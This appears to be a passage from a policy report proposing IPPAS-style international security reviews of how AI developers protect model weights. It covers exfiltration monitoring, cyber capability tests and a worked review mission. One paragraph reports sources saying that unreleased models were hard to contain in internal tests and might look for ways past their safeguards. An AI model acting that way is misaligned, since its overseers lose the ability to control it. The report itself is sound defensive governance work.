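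International review works less well when the defences themselves are secret. Hatz describes Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and security. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An AI developer would probably find it easy to discuss staff vetting with foreigners but much harder to discuss custom hardware meant to stop state hackers, which is the area where developers are furthest from the protection they need.

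### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Nuclear operators can discover a theft by counting what is left. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that under safeguards the IAEA also compares a site's inventory with data from its own inspections. If a store receives ten kilograms of material, sends out four and has only five left, someone has to explain the missing kilogram.

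An inventory check like the one used for nuclear material would not reveal stolen weights, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools, and the closest match for the nuclear inventory was a list of the hardware in a data centre. Even a perfect list would show only whether somebody had taken the machines. Krawec also rated its feasibility as low, because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

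This difference would not stop an advisory team from doing its main job, since IPPAS teams concentrate on preventing theft and worked for decades without a module on material accounting. The bigger problem is that a developer may never learn that its defences have failed. If someone copied its weights unnoticed, its staff could believe for years that their security worked, and would tell reviewers so in good faith. A team that took their word would repeat the error in its report.

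A developer can partly make up for this by monitoring what leaves its network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that defenders benefit from the large size of the weights and the fairly predictable data a model normally sends out. The attacker's main advantage is the enormous number of legitimate requests customers make every day. The paper covers only theft through that traffic, not other routes such as an employee's laptop or a stolen machine. Good monitoring might catch a theft in progress, but the lack of an alarm would be weaker evidence that nothing was stolen than a nuclear inventory that matches its records. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that an attacker may be able to work out approximate weights through ordinary use of a model, without taking the file.

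### Companies, standards and rival states

An IPPAS mission reviews a state and its regulator as well as particular sites, whereas model weights usually belong to a company. WANO already sends foreign experts to review companies' nuclear plants, so follow-up is a larger obstacle than private ownership. No American regulator licenses the way AI developers protect their weights, and a team's report might therefore go only to the company that would have to pay for the improvements.

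Belfield distinguishes an agency that monitors companies and their facilities from one that certifies whole jurisdictions, as ICAO does. IPPAS combines the two by reviewing a country's rules and then visiting a few sites to see how the rules work in practice. For AI, a review of national rules would be useful only where a country has enough of them. Experts could examine how the EU's AI Office supervises cybersecurity, but in the United States they would probably learn more from the companies.

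There is also no treaty or agreed international standard on protecting weights. RAND's security levels come closest to such a standard. Without agreed texts like those IPPAS experts cite, a developer could dismiss criticism as a reviewer's personal opinion.

But the standard doesn't have to be a treaty. IPPAS missions began nine years before states adopted the amendment, and early teams relied mainly on non-binding IAEA recommendations. Belfield suggests that governments could harmonise RAND's levels at international AI summits, because most companies and states already agree that more capable models need better security. Governments would still have to agree on what better security involves, and RAND's experts disagreed about that for the higher levels.

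Choosing reviewers is harder for AI labs than for nuclear sites. A country that already makes its own plutonium has little reason to steal a few kilograms from a country it is advising, but a country that is behind in AI could gain a great deal from a leading developer's weights. Many of the people qualified to review such a developer come from countries that compete with its home state, and they could tell their own intelligence services where its defences are weak.

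### How long would the advice stay useful?

The IAEA recommends a follow-up mission after three to five years. The United Kingdom's came about five years after its first mission, according to Daily Energy Insider's *IAEA missions seek to improve nuclear security*, and Finland once went ten years between missions. Gaps like these are reasonable for fences and guards, because a wall that delays an intruder for ten minutes this year will probably do about the same in four years.

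Attacks on computers are changing much faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the models' progress over eight months. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network in every completed run. That network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026), AISI had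 expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

These results don't show that the models could break into a frontier developer. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A set-up error also gave the models extra access at the start. Tests on real software and hardware produced more mixed results. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier of the two models solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for its predecessor, but neither solved any in the top category.

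The trend is still much too fast for reviews every few years. AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete by how long they would take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that rate continued, task length would grow about sixfold between annual reviews, 200-fold between reviews three years apart, and 7,000-fold between reviews five years apart. These figures are illustrative, not a forecast, because the trend may change. A model that can complete longer tasks also won't necessarily do proportionately more damage.

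Much of a team's advice would last longer than these figures suggest. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none exploited new weaknesses. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that most of the AI models that reached real systems during tests that summer also got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. A recommendation to cancel former contractors' accounts would therefore remain useful for years, and might become more urgent as attackers got faster.

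A team's judgement that a developer could stop a certain kind of attacker would go out of date much sooner. A company that kept out criminal gangs in January might fail to in December, with the same defences, because the gangs had better tools. Rapid change is therefore a bigger problem for assurance than for advice. A foreign government that relied on a two-year-old review could be badly misled even if the reviewers had been right at the time.

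### Unreleased models as targets

The models most worth stealing may be ones the public has never used. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

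If a company never releases a model, outsiders can't use it legitimately, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive. Some of these models could also help a thief break into other companies. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI responded by further testing its security controls.

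Secrecy about these models would also make a review harder to interpret. The amended Convention calls for stronger protection for more attractive material, and a nuclear reviewer can look up how dangerous a given quantity of plutonium is. The developer may be the only one who knows what an unreleased model can do, and even the developer may not fully understand it. A company could also leave its best model out of the review, and other governments might not know that the model existed. The Convention excludes military material, but it does so openly, so other governments know about that gap.

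The model itself may also be hard to contain because, unlike plutonium, it might look for ways past its safeguards. Mills's sources said models had been hard to contain in internal tests at both companies. Nuclear security offers little guidance on this problem. Reviewers of an AI developer would have to ask which systems its internal models can reach, including the ones that protect the weights.

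In one respect, weights are easier to protect than nuclear material, because they lose their value sooner. Open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests, and it later found smaller gaps. Within a year, anyone may therefore be able to download a model as capable as one stolen today, whereas plutonium remains usable in weapons for many lifetimes. But AISI cautioned that its finding did not predict whether open-weight models would match more recent advances. If developers stopped releasing their best models, rivals could no longer learn from their outputs, and a stolen copy might stay valuable for longer.

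### Which differences could a new design repair?

A review of AI developers would not have to copy IPPAS exactly. The table lists changes that could reduce each problem.

| Difference from nuclear security | Possible change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The owner is usually a company | Let companies host reviews, with their government's consent | The company could still ignore the advice |
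| No agreed standard | Write one for this purpose and revise it often | Disagreement about how to stop the strongest attackers |
| Rapid progress in AI | Review more often and put an expiry date on conclusions | A new model could make even a recent judgement obsolete |
| Unreleased models | Ask the host to include its most capable model | Reviewers would need a way to check that it had |
| Copying leaves nothing missing | Review how the host monitors outgoing data | No alarm would not prove that no theft had happened |
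| Reviewers may come from rival states | Limit what each reviewer can see | Less access would mean less assurance |

The lack of a standard and the role of companies are the easiest problems to deal with, because other industries have managed both. More frequent reviews would cost more, but they are affordable because there are few developers. The last two problems would remain under any arrangement between governments, because copying the weights leaves the original file on the developer's computers, and a rival would still have a reason to want them.

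New technology might eventually let rival states verify some rules on AI development without exposing their secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to verify rules on large-scale development, including security features in chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and interviews with staff. These methods are meant to protect models, data and code from theft during the checks. But many of the technical tools don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested, and the value of interviews depends on whether people can lie without being caught. The methods would also mainly show how a developer uses its chips, and would not prove that nobody had copied its weights. Poorly designed monitoring equipment could even give attackers another way to break in.

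After a nuclear theft, governments can still search for the material, and the Convention requires them to help one another recover it. But a government could seize one copy of a stolen model without knowing how many others existed. Preventing the first theft therefore matters even more for weights than for nuclear material. This strengthens the case for advisory visits that improve a developer's defences, even if those visits can't give foreign governments much assurance.

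## How could an international review of AI developers' security be set up and run?

Several researchers have proposed international checks on AI developers, but most of the proposals concern how dangerous a model is or how a company uses its chips. The proposals would also give inspectors more power than an IPPAS team has. A security review could still use some of the same organisations, and it would face some of the same objections.

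### Proposals that come closest

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". It would cover any private or public organisation that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would choose that threshold and examine the models above it. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause the model's development.

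Developers above the threshold would also need audits of their information security and risk management. Scholefield and colleagues propose that accredited private firms could do this work, and cite research suggesting that such audits are less likely than model tests to need sensitive information. That seems doubtful for audits of how model weights are secured, given what a reviewer would need to see. Scholefield and colleagues don't specify how weak a developer's security would have to be before governments stopped a training run.

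Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would write standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would start by checking whether companies kept their published promises, including whether their information security had reached the level they had set for their models. This is close to a security review, but Belfield doesn't explain how the agency would check a company's security.

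Inspections of data centres would come last and be narrow. Inspectors might check randomly chosen chips to see whether anyone had tampered with monitoring equipment. Belfield is cautious about inspections because American drug companies, fearing for their trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The agency would have power because countries that fell short of its standards could not import the most advanced chips. This threat would probably have little effect on the United States, which leads the existing export controls. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, partly because those allies fear Chinese espionage.

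Two other groups have studied how states could verify each other's compliance with AI agreements. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe mainly track the use of chips, but a security review could easily borrow one of them, confidential whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues consider these programmes relatively ready to use, but warn that their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

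*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judges that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could within five years if they made a serious effort. States can already verify agreements to share knowledge, provided that the state sharing the knowledge accepts the risk of misuse. This is encouraging for an advisory review, which is mostly an exchange of knowledge, but the risk of misuse would be large because the host would be showing foreigners how its defences work.

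IPPAS plays little or no part in this work. Scholefield and colleagues cite IAEA visits that assess safety culture but don't mention IPPAS. Belfield's description of the agency doesn't mention it either, nor does Baker and colleagues' summary or the abstract and contents list of Harack and colleagues' report. The omission is understandable, since researchers who want to enforce binding rules naturally look to safeguards, but it means they have given little attention to what an invited team could do without a treaty.

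### Where could a review be based?

| Possible home | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The network of AI institutes | Governments already run it, and some institutes work with developers | China is outside it |
| A new international body | It could admit any country | Negotiations could take years |
| An industry association | Its members know the technology best | Competitors would review one another |
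| A US-China arrangement | It would cover most of the world's AI computing power | Neither side trusts the other |

The institutes' network first met in November 2024. Belfield lists its members as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Its staff mostly test models, so a security review would need other specialists.

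An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on developers in its own country, because the testers need security clearances. Scholefield and colleagues conclude that institutes would have to accept one another's results. A host country could instead invite a foreign team to do its own review, but this would work only if the country let the team see enough.

In early 2025 China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The American institute would also be an awkward reviewer for a Chinese company. Hurel and colleagues describe how the US government refocused it in 2025 on national security, including the search for weaknesses and hidden foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems.

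A new body could be more neutral, but in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) doubt that an international AI regulator is realistic soon. They suggest that national authorities accredit outside evaluators in the meantime. Belfield points out that the IAEA took more than a decade after its founding to agree on its model for intrusive inspections. But an advisory service would need much less. A few governments could pay for a small office and start with willing hosts.

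Developers already coordinate through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 it described what outside assessors can add to a company's own tests of its models, such as confirming that the tests are sound and trying independent methods. A similar association, modeled on INPO, the American nuclear operators' institute, could run security reviews. But AI companies probably have more to gain from one another's secrets than electric utilities do, and foreign governments would have little reason to rely on an industry's private assessment of itself.

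### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. He called for more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The talks left out American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the first of its kind in the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

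Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both the dialogue and the channel but used the term AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

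These gaps remained in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Bessent expected the next talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, neither of which is about securing model weights. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month, and Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

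The channel is for use after a security failure, whereas a review is meant to prevent one. The channel could be useful if a criminal group stole a model, because both governments would want to know. But neither government could report a theft that the developer hadn't noticed. And if American officials suspected Chinese state hackers, they would be unlikely to warn Beijing.

Mutual accusations of this kind are one of the main obstacles to a joint review. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report mistrust and allegations of AI theft, but also say that some experts see cybersecurity as a possible area of cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told EconoTimes that the US and China might begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information.

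Parallel reviews would fit that approach. Each government would send its own experts to review its own developers against a standard both governments had agreed on, then give the other a short summary through the dialogue. Neither country would have to admit the other's specialists. But each would have to trust the other's reviewers to be honest, so the summaries would give little assurance.

The institutes' network is probably the best body to host the first few missions. It already exists, governments fund it, and its members include the home countries of several leading developers. China could run parallel reviews until it is willing to exchange experts.

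### A worked mission: the invitation and the team

The mission described below was designed for this report and is not a published proposal. In it, a small secretariat works for the institutes' network but doesn't test models itself. The host is a fictional developer that claims to protect its model weights at SL3, the middle level of RAND's scale.

The developer and its home government would issue the invitation together, because the developer controls access to its buildings and engineers and the government decides what foreigners may learn about sensitive technology. The agreement governing the reviews would last three years, so that nobody has to renegotiate it before each yearly visit. Any cloud company that stores the developer's model weights would sign it too.

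The review must cover the developer's most capable model, released or not. A senior executive confirms in a signed statement that it is included, and the home country's institute compares the statement with what it knows from its own tests. This check could still miss the newest model, because the institute may not know about it either.

The review team assesses the company against RAND's goals and measures for the security level that the company claims. The secretariat publishes a revised version of these every year, with parts of the draft SL5 standard for companies that aim higher. The team reports which measures are in place and how they performed. Because experts disagree about what would stop the strongest attackers, the team doesn't certify that the measures would stop a particular kind of attacker.

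The nine experts are a leader, two specialists in network security, and one each for data centre hardware, insider threats, physical security, suppliers, national rules and AI systems. The AI specialist finds out which parts of the company's network its own models can reach.

The secretariat proposes 15 candidates for the review team. The home government may reject anyone it considers a security risk, because no government would agree to a review without that power. The company may reject up to three people for any reason, as well as anyone who has worked for a competitor in the past two years. If fewer than nine candidates are left, the secretariat proposes more. Afterwards it tells the participating governments how many people the host rejected, but not who they were, so a host that had refused ten well-qualified experts would have to explain why.

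IPPAS experts all have the same standing once the host has approved them, but in a review of AI developers, the host may limit reviewers from rival countries to less sensitive subjects, such as national rules and company policy.

### What could they see without touching the weights?

Reviewers do not log in to systems that store model weights, and they do not open or copy the weights. Company staff operate those systems, and reviewers keep their notes on company computers, where the notes remain after the review. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar precautions for outsiders who test models, such as giving them only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. Otherwise, a thief could use a reviewer's forgotten account to get in.

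The team still needs evidence beyond what managers tell it. It receives an anonymised list of every time somebody opened the weights in the past three months, picks 20 entries at random and asks for their approval records. If 10% of the entries had no proper approval, the sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 18%. A clean sample would therefore suggest that carelessness isn't widespread, but it could easily miss a single dishonest engineer.

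Reviewers interview engineers without managers present. The company promises in writing not to punish anyone for answering questions within the agreed scope. This promise matters because of the dispute over dismissals at OpenAI. Employees can also send the team leader a confidential message during the visit, a modest version of the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues describe.

The most useful evidence would come from a drill with a dummy file. The company creates a file of random numbers as large as the real weights and protects it in the same way. Its own attack testers, or a firm it hires, then try to copy the file out of the network. The reviewers choose what access the testers start with, such as an engineer's stolen password. The staff who monitor the network don't know when the drill will happen.

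The drill lets the reviewers compare the time a thief needs to copy the file with the time the company needs to stop the theft, as a nuclear specialist compares the delay that barriers provide with the time guards need to arrive. For example, a thief copying a two-terabyte file at one gigabyte a second would need about 33 minutes. If the company limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the same theft would take about 23 days. A security team that needs a day to notice and cut the connection would be in time to stop only the slower theft. A real thief might compress the file or use several routes at once, so the reviewers should treat these copying times as upper limits.

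### From nuclear modules to AI modules

Unlike an IPPAS host, this one has to accept all the modules on its first mission, because a thief needs only one gap.

| IPPAS module | Version for AI developers | A question for the host |
|---|---|---|
| National review | The home country's rules, its help with vetting staff, and its warnings about attackers | Whom would the company call if it discovered a theft? |
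| Nuclear facility | Offices and data centres, and the people who work there | How many people can read the whole weights file? |
| Transport | The movement of weights between data centres | Who holds the encryption keys during a transfer? |
| Radioactive material | Less valuable targets, such as older models and unfinished versions from training | Does an almost finished model get the same protection as the final one? |
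| Computer security | Networks, access controls and the monitoring of outgoing data | Would slow copying over several weeks set off an alarm? |
| Material accounting (planned) | A register of every copy of the weights | Do the copies in storage match the register? |

Transport needs the most adaptation. A developer may train a model in one data centre and then send copies to several others that serve customers. Some of these data centres may belong to cloud companies or be in other countries. Staff have to encrypt each copy, send it over a network or carry it on a drive, check that it arrived intact and delete any temporary versions. As with nuclear shipments under the amended Convention, the sender stays responsible for a copy until the receiving data centre accepts it in writing.

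Checking the register of copies against the storage system can reveal copies that the company has forgotten, though it can't reveal a theft. Suppose the register lists four copies, but the reviewers see a fifth while watching a company engineer search the storage system. An engineer made it during a failed transfer eight months ago, and 30 people can still read it. The company knows of no theft, but an intruder could have taken this copy without getting past the stronger controls on the other four.

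### Findings, disclosure and follow-up

The team keeps the three IPPAS categories of recommendation, suggestion and good practice, and adds a fourth, urgent finding, for a weakness that an attacker could use at once, such as the forgotten copy. The team leader reports an urgent finding to the company the same day and to the home government within a week.

Every conclusion also carries a label that shows whether the reviewers were told about a measure, saw it or watched it being tested. Readers should have much more confidence in "the monitoring staff stopped the dummy file after 40 minutes" than in "the company says that it monitors outgoing data". The conclusions lapse after a year, or earlier if the company makes a major change, such as moving its weights to a new data centre.

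The full report goes to the company's board and the home government. Other governments get a graded result, which is the second-highest level of disclosure. It states whether the company met the level it claimed, met it in part or fell short, along with the main evidence label and the expiry date. It doesn't identify the modules where the review found problems, because that would help an attacker.

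Before the visit, the company and its government choose who will receive the result, so they can't share only good results. The secretariat sends the result after 90 days, which gives the company time to fix the worst problems. The public learns only the dates, the team leader's name, the level the company claimed and which governments will get the result. A nervous company could keep its first result private and start sharing results from its second mission, since otherwise the companies with the most to fix might never invite a team.

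Five experts, at least three of them from the original team, make a follow-up visit six months after each mission. They check every recommendation, repeat the dummy-file drill from a different starting point and look at anything that has changed. At the doubling rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete would still become about 2.4 times as long between the visits.

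### How many experts would it take?

Suppose eight developers take part. Each yearly mission takes nine experts three weeks, including preparation and writing, and each follow-up takes five experts two weeks.

- Missions: 8 × 9 × 3 = 216 expert-weeks
- Follow-ups: 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 expert-weeks
- Total: 296 expert-weeks a year

If a full-time expert works 44 to 46 weeks a year, this would take between six and seven people, about two and a half times what IPPAS needs for five missions a year with teams of eight. At the same rate, reviewing five developers would take about four full-time experts, and reviewing ten would take about eight.

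Finding qualified people would be harder than paying them. The eight missions have 72 places, so the secretariat would need 72 specialists if each joined one mission a year, or 36 if each joined two. The specialists who work with the SL5 Task Force would be obvious candidates, but some work for the companies that would host the missions. Many other qualified people work for intelligence agencies, and their presence would worry a host even if they came from a friendly country.

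If each expert-week costs $20,000, including travel, the reviewers would cost about $5.9 million a year. The secretariat, its secure offices and the companies' preparations would add to that. The programme would probably still cost far less than INPO's annual budget of about $110 million, so money isn't a strong argument against trying it.

### What the host and other governments would learn

| Question | The host | Another government |
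|---|---|---|
| Are the promised measures in place? | Yes, in detail for the systems the team saw | In outline, if it receives the result |
| Which weaknesses should the company fix first? | Yes | No |
| Did the monitoring staff stop the dummy file? | Yes, for the route the testers tried | Only indirectly, through the grade |
| Did the review cover the most capable model? | The company already knows | Only as far as it trusts the signed statement and the home institute |
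| Could a leading state steal the weights? | The team can identify gaps but can't rule it out | No |
| Has somebody already stolen them? | The team may find signs of a theft but can't rule one out | No |

As with IPPAS, the host gets much more out of the mission than other governments do. But other governments learn more than they would from an IPPAS press release, because they receive a grade, the kind of evidence behind it and its expiry date. They could use this to decide whether their own ministries should rely on the developer, or how urgently to prepare for a theft.

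A poor grade would be more informative than a good one. If reviewers watched testers copy out the dummy file, they would know that the defences had failed. If the testers didn't succeed, the defences might be strong, or the testers might have been less skilled than a real attacker. A good grade would therefore give fairly strong assurance that the company took security seriously, but much weaker assurance that its defences would stop a determined state.

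### If the company ignored the advice

Nothing would happen automatically if a company did not carry out a recommendation. The follow-up team would record this, and the board would read it in the next report. After a theft, directors would find it harder to claim they had not known about the weakness. That might be enough to get a cheap repair done, but it might not persuade them to delay a profitable model for several months.

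The home government would have more influence. It could require the missing measure in its own contracts with the developer, or offer to help vet staff if the developer adopts the measure. California could fine the developer if its published safety framework had promised the measure. But engineers would be less frank with the team if their answers might be used in a court case, so the agreement should let regulators read the recommendations but not the interview notes.

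Other governments could complain to the home government, stop buying the company's services or strengthen their own defences, but they couldn't order the company to do anything. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty would let governments pause a dangerous model, and Belfield's agreement would cut off a country's supply of chips. If the mission carried penalties like these, the visitors would effectively become inspectors, and a company would have a strong reason to choose an easy drill and say as little as possible.

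The company could also stop inviting teams when its three-year agreement ran out. Its last grade would then lapse, and other governments wouldn't know whether it was hiding something or just no longer wanted to be reviewed. If the home government didn't object, the secretariat could only offer another review.
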